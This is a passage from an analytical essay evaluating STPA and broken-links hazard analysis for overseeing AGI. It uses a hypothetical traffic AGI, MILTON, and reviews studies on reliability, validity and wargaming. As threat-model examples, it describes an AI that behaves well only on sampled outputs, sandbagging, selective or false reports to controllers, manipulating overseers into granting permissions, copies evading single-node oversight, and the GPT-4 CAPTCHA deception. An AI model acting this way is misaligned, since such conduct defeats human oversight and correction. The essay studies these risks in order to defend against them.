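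Many of the causes lie with people and institutions. Regulators may fall behind, or governments may mistake a lucky absence of accidents for safety and relax the rules. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that control often degrades gradually, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. They recommend regular audits and a safety check whenever someone changes the system. In the traffic example, an audit could reveal that the controllers had stopped practising suspensions, even if no vehicle had crashed.

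Barrett and colleagues also report that a 2025 study by Simon Mylius found STPA could identify causes that unstructured hazard analyses may miss.

### Watching for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues tested the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any that discuss a planned bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat. The controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with threats they learn of from other sources. They can change the terms the agent looks for, update it or withdraw it.

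The unsafe control actions include failing to withdraw an inadequate agent, withdrawing it too late and putting it back into service before it is ready. Some possible causes are ordinary, such as the controllers miscalculating the agent's error rate or taking so long to approve new search terms that the plotters have already changed their language.

Other causes require an unusually capable agent. In one, the agent works out which chats the controllers will sample and behaves well only on those, so the samples make it look better than it is. Comparing its flags with outside information is a better safeguard, because the agent cannot so easily hide a plot that the agency has discovered by other means. In another, the agent finds better signs of a plot than the controllers' search terms. The controllers notice that it has stopped flagging those terms and force it to flag them again, which makes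 a missed bomb more likely.

The example is limited because it lists only the explosion as a loss, although one table entry also mentions people affected by false alarms. In another scenario, the agent puts privacy first because of its training and does not flag chats that would identify the people in them. The researchers treat this only as a danger. If they had also listed wrongful arrest or needless surveillance as losses, some of this behaviour might have counted as protection.

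The example also mixes two meanings of loss of control. Under STAMP, a controller who miscalculates an error rate has lost control because a safety constraint has lapsed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The controller who miscalculated could still switch the agent off at any time. The agent that deceives its samplers comes closer to the European sense. A framework that finds many ordinary mistakes may therefore be poor at finding the cases that worry AI safety researchers most.

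Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had invented both the framework and the agency they applied it to, and they did not compare it with any other approach. They also acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every route to loss of control.

They are open about what they left out. The loop does not cover:

- interactions between several AI agents;
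- an AI that improves itself or changes its own training;
- an AI that acts as the controller or shares that role with people;
- systems with no single controller, and malicious people who interfere with control;
- the managers and regulators above the controllers, except for the constraints they set.

MILTON would fall under several of these headings because it learns, takes orders from people and gives orders to vehicles. The loop could represent MILTON and all its traffic as one process controlled by people, but this would hide MILTON's own control of the vehicles, where a failure might cause a convoy to crash.

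The framework treats misaligned goals as a possible cause, and analysts use it to examine how controllers might fail to notice or correct them, not to align an AI's goals with people's. Barrett and colleagues state that its use on AGI is an open question and that there can be no evidence for it yet. They suggest that if an AGI turned out to be uncontrollable, the modelling could still be useful because it might convince designers not to build it.

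### Dobbe's case against "safe" general-purpose AI

Barrett and colleagues offer STPA as an addition to existing work on AI safety. Roel Dobbe argues that much of that work is misdirected. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Dobbe writes from the system safety tradition, to which STAMP belongs.

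One of his main claims is that people mistake AI safety for model reliability. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, which Leveson and Thomas discuss, shows how the two differ. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers had expected but nobody had written into the software's requirements. The software did what its requirements specified, and in that sense was reliable, but it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface and destroyed the spacecraft.

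Dobbe concludes that engineers can design safety only into whole systems, not into AI models alone. He doubts that technical fixes added after a model is built will be enough. He also objects to calling harm "unintended" when it comes from foreseeable malfunctions. On this view, a hospital that uses a model known to invent facts cannot call the resulting mistakes unintended.

His strongest conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. He bases this partly on what he calls the "curse of flexibility", which in software engineering refers to the ease with which people can add functions to a program until nobody can foresee everything it might do. He also argues that faith in ever larger models contributes to hazards.

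The first step of STPA offers some support for this conclusion, because it requires analysts to name a system, its boundary and the losses to prevent. They can do this for an AGI that manages traffic, but not for a general-purpose model that might end up in a hospital, a bank or a missile, because the hazards depend on where people use it.

However, a developer is also a system, with staff, computers, tests and rules about who may use its models. Analysts could draw its control structure and list hazards that do not depend on any later use of a model, such as the model copying itself to computers outside the company. Dobbe's argument is therefore a good reason to reject a safety certificate for a model considered alone, but a weaker reason to think that a developer could never keep a general-purpose model within safe limits.

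The distinction matters for AGI because AGI is general-purpose by definition. If Dobbe is right, the designers of MILTON could at most show that it was safe in a particular road network, with particular controllers and a working suspension command. They would have to repeat the analysis if the government also put it in charge of the railways.

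## How reliable and valid the methods are

If engineers have to repeat a hazard analysis for every system that an AGI runs, the reliability and validity of the method matter. A method is reliable if one analyst gets the same results twice for an unchanged system (intra-rater reliability), or if different analysts get the same results for it (inter-rater reliability). It is valid if the results are right. Human factors researchers can judge validity by comparing an analyst's list of risks with one drawn up by experts (concurrent validity), or by waiting to see whether the predicted events happen (predictive validity).

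A method can be reliable without being valid, because analysts who share a blind spot will agree and miss the same risk. But if analysts' lists of risks differ widely, most of the lists must be wrong or incomplete.

Nobody can test predictions about an AGI against events until one exists. Reliability is much easier to test, since a second team only has to repeat the analysis. Systems ergonomics has done little testing of either validity or reliability. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists the lack of reliability and validity evidence among the discipline's long-standing problems, along with a shortage of methods that can predict behaviour.

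### Scoring a list of risks

The tests that do exist use signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements that is also common in medicine and machine learning. For example, an expert might judge 20 of the 100 possible failures in a broken-links table to be dangerous, while a trainee marks 25, of which 12 are on the expert's list.

| | Expert: dangerous | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
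| **Trainee: dangerous** | 12 hits | 13 false alarms |
| **Trainee: harmless** | 8 misses | 67 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 12/20, or 0.60, and the false alarm rate is 13/80, or 0.16. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four numbers, with H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

For the trainee this is (804 − 104) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75), which is 700 / 1,732, or 0.40. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) treats 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. To measure reliability instead of validity, researchers replace the expert's judgements with the trainee's own from a month earlier, or with another trainee's.

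The coefficient has two weaknesses that matter for AGI. First, it depends on how many harmless items the table contains. If someone added 100 failures too trivial for either the expert or the trainee to mark, the trainee's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.48 with no improvement in judgement. Second, it gives every risk the same weight, so overlooking the loss of an AGI's objectives lowers a trainee's score as much as overlooking a late parking notice.

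### Weak to moderate scores

The most direct evidence comes from *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which tested STPA, broken-links analysis and Net-HARMS. In Net-HARMS, analysts look for what could go wrong with each task in a system, then for new risks that arise when those problems interact.

Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured how stable each participant's results were and how well they matched a reference standard. All three methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity. STPA identified the most risks, but there were no statistically significant differences between the methods. If the researchers used the scale above, weak to moderate means a coefficient of about 0.2 to 0.5, which would make the invented trainee typical.

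The finding is more credible because Neville Stanton, who had developed broken-links analysis with Catherine Harvey, would presumably have liked a better result. The same five researchers had already reported weak to moderate scores for Net-HARMS in a conference paper, *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021). The two papers may draw on the same sessions, so they are best counted as one result.

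The road study used broken-links analysis after this test was published, but McLean and colleagues do not mention the scores among their limitations. They say that members of their team developed the method and understand it deeply. That is a fair defence if poor scores come mainly from inexperience, but nobody seems to have measured whether a method's developers agree with one another more than other users do.

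### Thirty practitioners and one fatal crash

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* gives a more detailed picture, but it covers methods for explaining past accidents rather than identifying what could go wrong in the future. The study tested AcciMap, which places the causes of an accident on the levels of a system and links them; AcciNet, which attaches causes to a network of tasks; and STAMP-CAST, the accident analysis method based on STAMP.

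Thirty people who worked in human factors or safety attended a training day and practised each method on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. They then spent an hour under exam conditions applying each one to the March 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. Four weeks later they repeated the Uber analysis. The researchers also compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

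| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

No method came close to 0.8. Analysts were more consistent in placing causes than in linking them. With AcciMap, the average hit rate between a participant's two attempts was 0.76 for placing causes on levels of the system, but only 0.36 for drawing the links between them. This is a bad sign for systems methods, whose main claimed advantage is that they capture the relationships between parts.

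The exercise was also easier than real work because the researchers gave participants the list of causes and, for STAMP-CAST, a finished control structure. Analysts of an AGI have to produce both themselves. The help participants received may partly explain why STAMP-CAST scored better on agreement between analysts, although the researchers also credit its simple set of control and feedback failures.

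However, the participants were new to the methods. Only two of the thirty reported medium or high expertise in STAMP-CAST, and none did in AcciNet. Practice would probably raise the scores, but it is unclear by how much.

Published analyses by specialists don't agree much better. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four studies of the *Sewol* ferry accident in South Korea. According to the 2023 test, the causes that different analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used STAMP-CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap, and the overlap between methods was as low as 8%. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and Walker) compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis and judged the validity of all three accident methods unsatisfactory.

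### Whether several analysts are better than one

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that individual participants using Net-HARMS did poorly when compared with an expert analysis. Pooling each group's results is a possible remedy, since it improved validity significantly.

Combining several analysts' lists catches more of the dangerous failures but also adds more false alarms. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 possible failures are dangerous. Suppose that each analyst spots 40% of the dangerous ones and wrongly marks 10% of the harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. One analyst lists 16 failures, eight of them dangerous. Five analysts together find 92% of the dangerous failures (1 − 0.6⁵) but also mark 41% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9⁵), so their combined list has about 51 entries, of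 which 18 are dangerous.

According to the 2023 test, pooling results from an unreliable method is inadvisable because it adds false alarms as well as hits. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. For an AGI in charge of a state's roads, reading 33 unnecessary entries is a small burden if it reveals ten more real dangers. The burden would be much greater if engineers had to build a safeguard against every entry.

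When Dallat and colleagues asked subject matter experts to look at the false alarms, the experts thought some might be credible risks. The reference list, which two of the researchers had written, was therefore probably incomplete, and participants may have been marked down for identifying risks it left out. Validity scores in this literature measure agreement with a particular list, so they could understate how good the analysts are.

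Pooling works because analysts make different mistakes. The road study made little use of this, because one author broke all the links and the others only reviewed and revised the result. The eight authors had worked together on related projects and probably shared many assumptions. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not publish how often they disagreed, which would have been the easiest reliability figure to collect.

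The evidence on which method to choose is thin. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared Net-HARMS, broken links, STPA and FRAM (a method for studying how ordinary variations in a system's functions combine). They applied all four to a hypothetical workplace and checked the results against a benchmark. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. But each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have scored best because its analyst was the most skilled.

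### Predictions about systems that exist

Broken-links analysis has a short record on real systems, where its predictions could in principle be checked. The obvious study to check is Stanton and Harvey's, on Hawk jets and a frigate. A jet struck the sea in 2000, but that was long before the analysis, so the crash can't count as a successful prediction. The expert who checked the networks had also supplied the information in them. A better check would be to compare the study's 137 risks with near misses on later training flights.

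In *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach*, Lane, Salmon and colleagues reversed the method's usual aim by looking for the broken links that would most damage a darknet market, an online marketplace that hides its users' identities and deals largely in illegal goods. The critical points included the information involved in registering, depositing funds, telling buyers what was for sale and settling disputes.

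These weak points are plausible, though anyone who had used an online shop might have named most of them. The study is easier to test than most, because police and criminals both disrupt such markets. If a market's deposit system failed one week and its dispute messages failed another week, researchers could see which failure reduced trade more. No published work appears to have compared the findings of this study or the Hawk study with later events.

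### Risks of an imagined system

A further difficulty for studies of AGI is that the risks analysts find depend on the system they have imagined. McLean and colleagues call this the envisioned world problem, a term they take from a 1999 paper by Dekker and Woods.

The road study assumes that drivers will still steer some vehicles in 2050. If automated vehicles had replaced all the others by then, four of the 33 agents would disappear: manual vehicles, manual drivers, partly automated vehicles and their drivers. Every risk on their links with MILTON would also disappear, including two of the study's published examples, in which drivers of partly automated vehicles do not hear about traffic or road conditions.

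The risks also depend on who owns the system. MILTON belongs to a government and has public goals. If a company ran it and earned a fee for each journey, the company would have a reason to keep people driving and might be slow to tell the state about bus routes that would reduce traffic. An analyst could find that risk only by changing MILTON's owner in the analysis.

McLean and colleagues explain the lack of outside validation by saying that, as far as they know, nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads, "hence there are no available experts".

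Experts could find mistakes in the parts of the model they know, although none of them could say whether an AGI would behave like MILTON. Most of the 363 risks concern ordinary exchanges of information. A police officer could say whether insurers really use crash data as they do in the model, and traffic engineers could check the links between road sensors and signals. AI researchers who study deception could assess the entries in which MILTON hides its plans.

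The reply also has no bearing on reliability. A second team with no more expertise than the first could take the published description of MILTON, draw its own networks and break the links. If the two teams' lists of risks differed greatly, readers would know that the results depended heavily on who did the analysis. Judging by the scores for broken-links analysis, the lists would probably differ that much.

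One way to cope with the envisioned world problem is to analyse several versions of the future instead of one. Analysts could be more confident in risks that appear whether MILTON is public or private, and whether or not people still drive, than in risks that appear in only one version. Analysing several versions would multiply work that is already slow.

### A count of risks and a measure of risk

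Even a reliable and valid list of risks would not show how dangerous a system is. In ordinary risk assessment, a risk's size depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. For example, a traffic system with ten listed risks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of killing one person, would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A system with a single risk that had the same yearly chance of killing 10,000 people would cause an average of ten deaths a year, a thousand times as many.

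The road study gives counts, but neither it nor the combat aircraft study gives probabilities for the risks it lists. This is defensible, because AGIs have no failure records and any figure would be largely a guess. Safety engineers who use STPA also distrust such estimates for complex systems, and the failure of the airliner batteries illustrates why. But decision makers with a limited budget still need to know which of 363 risks to deal with first.

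Nuclear regulators face the same problem but have better data. They have long relied on probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine the failure rates of components to estimate how often a serious accident will occur. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, investigated how its staff could review STPA analyses submitted by companies. It held six seminars, four workshops and a forum on how STPA relates to probabilistic assessment, and its staff were able to learn the concepts. A regulator could use STPA to find ways a plant might become unsafe, then estimate probabilities for those where it has data.

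For an AGI, analysts could at least sort risks by the harm they might do and whether people could recover. Missing financial data might lead a transport company to overspend, but it could correct its budget the following year. If MILTON stopped accepting commands, people might never get the chance to correct the failure. This ranking needs no probabilities, and it would put the few entries on human control ahead of the many on congestion.

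### Language models as analysts

Much of this work is laborious, and language models are cheap and fast. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. Both performed weakly, although ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up properly on its own earlier answers.

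That second fault is serious because STPA counts an action as unsafe only if it leads to a hazard the analyst has already named. Without that link to a hazard, a model's table of mistakes can still be convincing, but it is not an STPA. However, the models in this test are at least a year old and later ones are considerably more capable, so the result is weak evidence about what a model could do in October 2026.

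A more modest use of software is to lay out STPA's grid of control actions and the four ways each can be unsafe, and leave people to judge the entries. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggests something similar for AcciMap, in which software would list the causes and analysts would pick the relationships between them, perhaps with suggestions from a language model. According to the paper, nobody has tested this idea.

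Broken-links analysis could benefit most from using a model. Breaking every link in the road study's social network would probably have produced nearly 4,000 entries, which a model could draft in an afternoon. People would still have to read the entries and pick out the trivial ones, but they could do that far faster than they could write the entries themselves.

However, a language model is a poor substitute for an independent analyst, because it has probably learned from published work on AGI risk, including that of the researchers whose results it would be checking. Five runs of one model are also not equivalent to five analysts, because the runs are likely to share mistakes, and pooling results helps only when the mistakes differ.

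### A fair test

When the road study began, its researchers could reasonably say that nothing like MILTON existed to test their methods on. Companies now use AI agents that plan, send messages and act on other computer systems, so researchers can test the methods on those agents.

Suppose a group of hospitals plans to let an AI agent book and move patients' appointments. The agent will read referrals, check staff rotas and exchange messages with a transport company's agent. Before it starts work, researchers recruit twenty teams of safety practitioners and assign them at random. Five teams use STPA, five use broken links, five use broken nodes, and five discuss what might go wrong, without a method, for the same number of hours. No team includes anyone who developed the methods. The discussion groups are essential because a method isn't worth using if teams find no more risks with it than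 they would by talking. The tests of STPA and broken links described above compared methods mainly with one another and with a reference list.

Each team has to predict events that somebody could observe, such as "the agent cancels an appointment because it has read an out-of-date referral". "Poor communication" would not qualify. Teams also give the probability that each event will happen within six months. They then seal their lists, and the hospitals keep full logs. Afterwards, assessors who do not know which team made which predictions compare them with the logs, counting near misses as well as harm.

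The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, suits this purpose. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A team that gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If one in five events given that chance happens, the team averages 0.16, while a team that always answers 50% averages 0.25. Assigning five teams to each method would also show how closely teams using the same method agree.

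Sealing the lists creates an ethical problem. If a team foresees that the agent could cancel urgent cancer treatment, the hospitals should know at once. But if the hospitals then prevent the cancellations, the prediction will look like a false alarm. An independent safety officer could read every list before the launch and warn the hospitals of anything that might kill or injure a patient, and the assessors would leave those predictions out of the score.

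Researchers would learn little about rare disasters from six months of appointments, and perhaps nothing about an agent that conceals what it is doing, since the logs might not show it. They could study concealment in a simulated hospital. They would secretly instruct the agent to hide certain cancellations from staff, give the teams only the ordinary description of the system, and build the safeguards each team recommended. Because they would know what they had told the agent to hide, they could see which safeguards exposed it without relying on an expert's list.

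## Where the methods' assumptions fail for highly capable systems

Sealed predictions could show how well the methods work on a hospital's booking agent, but a good result would not show how well they would work on an AGI far more able than the people analysing it. Analysts who use these methods make five assumptions that are reasonable for a ferry or a frigate but become less reasonable as a system's abilities grow. They assume that danger comes from missing information, that their diagram includes every link, and that the AGI is one agent with fixed abilities. They also assume that a less able controller can control a more able process, and that they can foresee what the process would do.

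### False reports over working links

In broken-links analysis, analysts ask what happens when a piece of information does not arrive. Suppose that MILTON, the AGI in the road study, raises night-time speeds so that freight moves faster. Crashes in the city fall for other reasons, while deaths on country roads rise. Each month MILTON sends its controllers an accurate, punctual report of the crash total for the whole state, which has fallen, so they keep the new speeds. Analysts who had considered only missing crash data would not have identified this risk.

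Controllers whose screens go blank know that something is wrong and can telephone the police, but those who receive a false or selective report have no reason to check it. McLean and colleagues mention a real case of a false message, which OpenAI reported in 2023. GPT-4 used a working communication link to tell a person that it was a human with impaired vision, and so persuaded them to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

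The method's developers know about this gap. One of Stanton's 2023 slides restates the method's premise about failures to communicate and adds "or the communication of wrong information". His analysis of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, which marks the parts of the EAST networks that failed, includes an example in which the vehicle's software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle. It is unclear whether anyone has since extended broken-links analysis to such cases.

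An extension would be easy to design. For each item on each link, analysts could add two rows, one in which the item is false and one in which it is true but misleading because it leaves something out. The nine failures in the invented four-agent network would become 27, and the road study's 363 risks would become more than a thousand. The new rows would show where controllers need a second source, such as a monthly count of country deaths straight from the police.

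STPA analysts already ask these questions. Barrett and colleagues include feedback that is partial, wrong or manipulated, and describe an AI that manipulates what its controllers see to avoid oversight. This assumption is a weakness of one method, and analysts can drop it if they accept a longer table, though they would still have to guess which items an AGI would falsify. When the police figures contradict MILTON's, the controllers have to decide which to believe, perhaps after MILTON has offered a plausible explanation for the difference.

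### Links that nobody drew

Stanton and Harvey accept that analysts can never know whether a network is complete. They prefer to call it "useful", because it may lack connections that nobody observed, reported or documented. Later they describe broken links as a structured way to identify "all of the risks" in a system, but this can be true only of risks on links that the analysts have already drawn.

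On a frigate, gaps in the diagram come mostly from what the analysts don't know, and they shrink as the analysts interview more of the crew. Capable AI agents can also create links after the analysts have finished. If a company tested a thousand agents, intending each to work alone, and they began to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, a diagram of the intended system would show no links between them.

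Analysts could run the procedure in reverse and suppose that each absent link appears. The four-agent network has seven absent links, including one from the AGI to road users that would let it influence them directly. The road study's social network would have about 510 to examine. This would catch new links between known agents but not new nodes, such as a message board. Nobody could list all the nodes MILTON might reach if it were connected to the internet, a case the road study did not consider.

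A better approach is to treat the diagram as a rule instead of a description. Designers decide which links the system may use, block the others and log all traffic, so that a message outside the permitted links is a warning sign in itself. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly recommends giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires and limiting its "affordances", the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world.

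They also warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. MILTON could truthfully tell its controllers that ambulances would arrive sooner if it could change hospital rotas. If the controllers approve the new link, the log will show nothing irregular, because the link is now permitted. Each new permission therefore needs its own analysis, ideally by people who do not depend on MILTON for their information. The diagram probably won't describe any highly capable system accurately, and its value as a rule depends on the barriers that enforce it and the people who can change it.

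### One node and many copies

In the road study, MILTON, the traffic AGI, is one node among 33, but software can run that many copies at once. Suppose one copy of MILTON directs the vehicles and another reports to the controllers. A vehicle's report of ice reaches the first copy but not the second, which correctly tells the controllers that it has no record of ice. A diagram that represents MILTON as a single node would not show this failure, because the report has reached MILTON and no link is broken.

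If an AGI runs as several copies, analysts can draw each copy separately, but the diagram grows quickly. A group of *k* copies has *k*(*k* − 1) possible one-way links, which is 90 for ten copies and 9,900 for a hundred. Grouping copies by their job would keep the number manageable. STPA analysts would have to reconsider the command to suspend the AGI, because controllers might suspend one copy while another continued to direct half of a convoy.

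Having one agent check another's work is also a weaker safeguard when both are copies of the same model. If two human inspectors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time. Two copies of one model may miss the same 10%. The second copy could then add almost nothing, even though the diagram shows two agents and a link between them.

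Changes in ability are harder to draw. McLean and colleagues expect MILTON to keep learning, and suggest that it may be beneficial to connect its pieces of information more tightly as it becomes more intelligent, but their networks show the system at only one moment. At launch, for example, MILTON might only count complaints from the public. Three years later, it might use the same complaints to work out which residents would organise against a road closure, and schedule closures for when they are away. The agents, the link and the information would not have changed, but the system would have become dangerous in a new way.

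The control loop that Barrett and colleagues use can represent controllers who underestimate an AI, for instance because it deliberately performed badly in tests ("sandbagging"), but not the self-improvement that would keep making their estimate out of date.

The government could instead make the assumption true by stopping MILTON from learning while in service, releasing improvements in numbered versions and requiring a new analysis before each version controls any roads. MILTON would then adapt more slowly, which would mean more crashes and congestion. The arrangement would fail if MILTON could improve without a new version, for instance by writing better tools for itself. Despite these limits, this assumption is easier to make true than the one about links, because people decide when to install an update.

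### A chief executive and a large organisation

When STPA analysts model people as the controller and an AGI as the controlled process, the AGI may understand far more than the people do. Barrett and colleagues reply that analysts have already applied STPA to systems in which a weaker intelligence, such as a chief executive, controls a "super-intelligence", an organisation of thousands of people, through layers of management. They add that humans and AIs are both "grown", both depend on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and may both understand their own situation and deceive others.

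The comparison does show that controllers need not be able to do the work they control. An airline's chief executive may be unable to fly a plane or repair an engine, but can ground the fleet after a crash and read accounts that outside auditors have checked.

However, the chief executive's job is possible in large part because the employees are human, not because of the layers of management. Employees have different interests and often disagree. Most of them need their salaries, some will report a fraud, and a plot among thousands of people is hard to keep secret. Copies of an AGI might all pursue the same goal and have no reason to report one another. An organisation also acts at human speed, which gives the chief executive time to respond. If MILTON revises its plans every second and its controllers need ten minutes to discuss one, it will have made 600 revisions by the time they decide.

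Barrett and colleagues state most of these doubts themselves. They write that AIs may differ in kind from people in speed, in how hard they pursue a goal and in how far they can scale up deception, and that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from controlling a human organisation. They note that when the process works against its controller, the outcome may depend on which can observe, interpret, decide and act faster. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people can control systems they don't fully understand, but weak evidence that they could control one that outthinks them and tries to escape.

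The direction of control can also reverse, which some researchers call "control inversion". Suppose MILTON learns that its controllers approve plans when the screen shows journey times to hospitals and reject them when it shows road closures, so it shows them journey times. The display is still feedback on the diagram and the approval is still a command, but MILTON is now steering the controllers. Analysts could look for this by drawing a second diagram with MILTON as the controller and the people as the process, and asking which of its displays would lead the people to an unsafe decision.

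A deeper objection is that if an AGI cannot be controlled at all, no effective control structure exists and there is little point in drawing one. Barrett and colleagues reply that the modelling could still show designers that they should not build the system. In the example of the tight convoy approaching an icy bridge, analysts could report that the design has no safe command even if they knew nothing about the AGI's goals.

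This result applies to only one design, and the designers would normally respond by changing it. Even if a hundred designs failed, an untried one might be safe. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a ministry could see a neat diagram with a command for every hazard and wrongly believe that it controls the system. The framework is also an odd basis for deciding not to build, since Barrett and colleagues say it is not meant to answer whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems.

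Even a clear result might not stop the project. According to one account of dependence, decision-makers who have committed money and reputation to an AI are reluctant to admit problems that would require shutting it down. A clear result would be more likely to stop the project if a regulator required the developer to prove, before the system could operate, that it had a working command for every hazard.

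### Predicting a more capable opponent

In every method described so far, the list of risks depends on what the analysts can imagine. Analysts may predict that an AGI would try to avoid being switched off but be unable to say how it would do so. Similarly, a weak chess player can confidently predict that a grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will play.

STPA-Sec, the version of STPA for security, deals with part of this problem. Analysts follow the usual steps, then ask how an intelligent attacker could cause each unsafe control action. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested it with a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base, with AI agents that let one person supervise them all. The defending team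 used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attacking team used a modified version and had incomplete knowledge of the system.

The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten at least partly succeeded. In one attack, the attackers planned to create ambiguous signals in one place and enter from another, because a drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous. The defenders had no safeguard against this. Another attack, in which intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had a tagging system to identify their own side.

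Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. They also agreed on most of the hazards. The only one the defenders missed was a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues explain the agreement by saying that hazards do not depend on how a system is built. The routes to a hazard do depend on it, and the defenders missed about half of those routes.

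This suggests that analysts should trust their list of hazards more than their list of scenarios, and choose safeguards that work however a hazard arises. If a vehicle's brakes and speed limiter physically prevent it from going too fast to stop, the designers don't have to guess why an AGI might order it to speed up. Reliability tests also support this approach, since analysts were better at locating the causes of an accident than at linking them.

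The wargame is weak evidence about how the method would perform against an AGI. Its attackers were people, and it had no comparison group of defenders without STPA-Sec. At least one attack, which used printed patterns to confuse the drones' cameras, needed practical testing to determine its outcome. An AGI would also have an advantage over these attackers because it would start inside the system, with valid permissions and perhaps detailed knowledge of the safeguards. A closer test would have one team play MILTON, with all its permissions, and try to pursue a bad goal without the controllers noticing.

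Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one safeguard, such as the ice sensor that bypasses the AGI, may prevent both. But a flaw matters much more when an opponent can look for it. If cameras cover 99 of a state's 100 busiest junctions, only about 1% of random faults at those junctions will go unseen. An AGI that knows which junction has no camera could use that junction every time.

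### Simulating the whole system

Simulation could relax two of the assumptions, because a computer can follow many agents over many years. In an agent-based simulation, researchers give each agent rules and watch what the whole group does. This suits problems such as traffic jams, in which no single agent has failed. Stanton and Harvey cite research that used agent-based modelling to study how information flows in maritime search and rescue. To model feedback over time, researchers instead write equations for a few quantities that affect one another.

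An invented model shows why time matters. Suppose that when MILTON starts work, its controllers can handle 90% of emergencies without it. They make as many decisions as their skill allows and leave the rest to MILTON. Skill fades without practice, so each year they lose a fraction of their skill equal to 20% of the share of decisions they leave to MILTON. If *S* is their skill this year, next year's skill is *S* × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − *S*)).

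| Years since launch | Emergencies controllers could handle alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 15 | 33% |
| 20 | 15% |

In the first year, the controllers lose less than two percentage points, which an inspector might reasonably ignore. By the twelfth, they are losing about five a year, because declining skill leads them to practice less, which reduces their skill further. A static network would show the same controllers and links throughout.

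The figures are invented, and a real model would need data on how quickly skills fade. A more serious limit is that MILTON, the AGI, would follow rules that researchers wrote for the agent-based simulation. Its interactions with other agents could surprise them, but it could not produce a plan beyond their imagination. Researchers could use a real AI model instead, which would behave less predictably, but if it recognised the simulation it might behave better there than on real roads. Simulation therefore addresses the static nature of diagrams well but only partly makes up for the analysts' limited foresight.

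### Analysing again during operation

The other remedy is to repeat the analysis while the system runs. The history of the Hawk flights that Stanton and Harvey studied includes a reason to do this. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

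An AGI traffic manager that had performed well for a few years would encourage the same belief. Barrett and colleagues recommend audits, which could detect weak signals before people lose control, and they count even a lack of audits as a signal. They argue that accident investigators should ask why the organisation let its controls decay instead of correcting only the event that triggered the failure.

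Repeated analysis helps with new links, copies and abilities, because analysts can update the diagram from logs and from what the system has done. It helps less with deception, because MILTON may supply many of the records that the analysts use. If each analysis takes three months and MILTON changes every week, the analysis will always be out of date, so repetition can keep up only if people control how fast MILTON changes.

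### Failures the methods describe well

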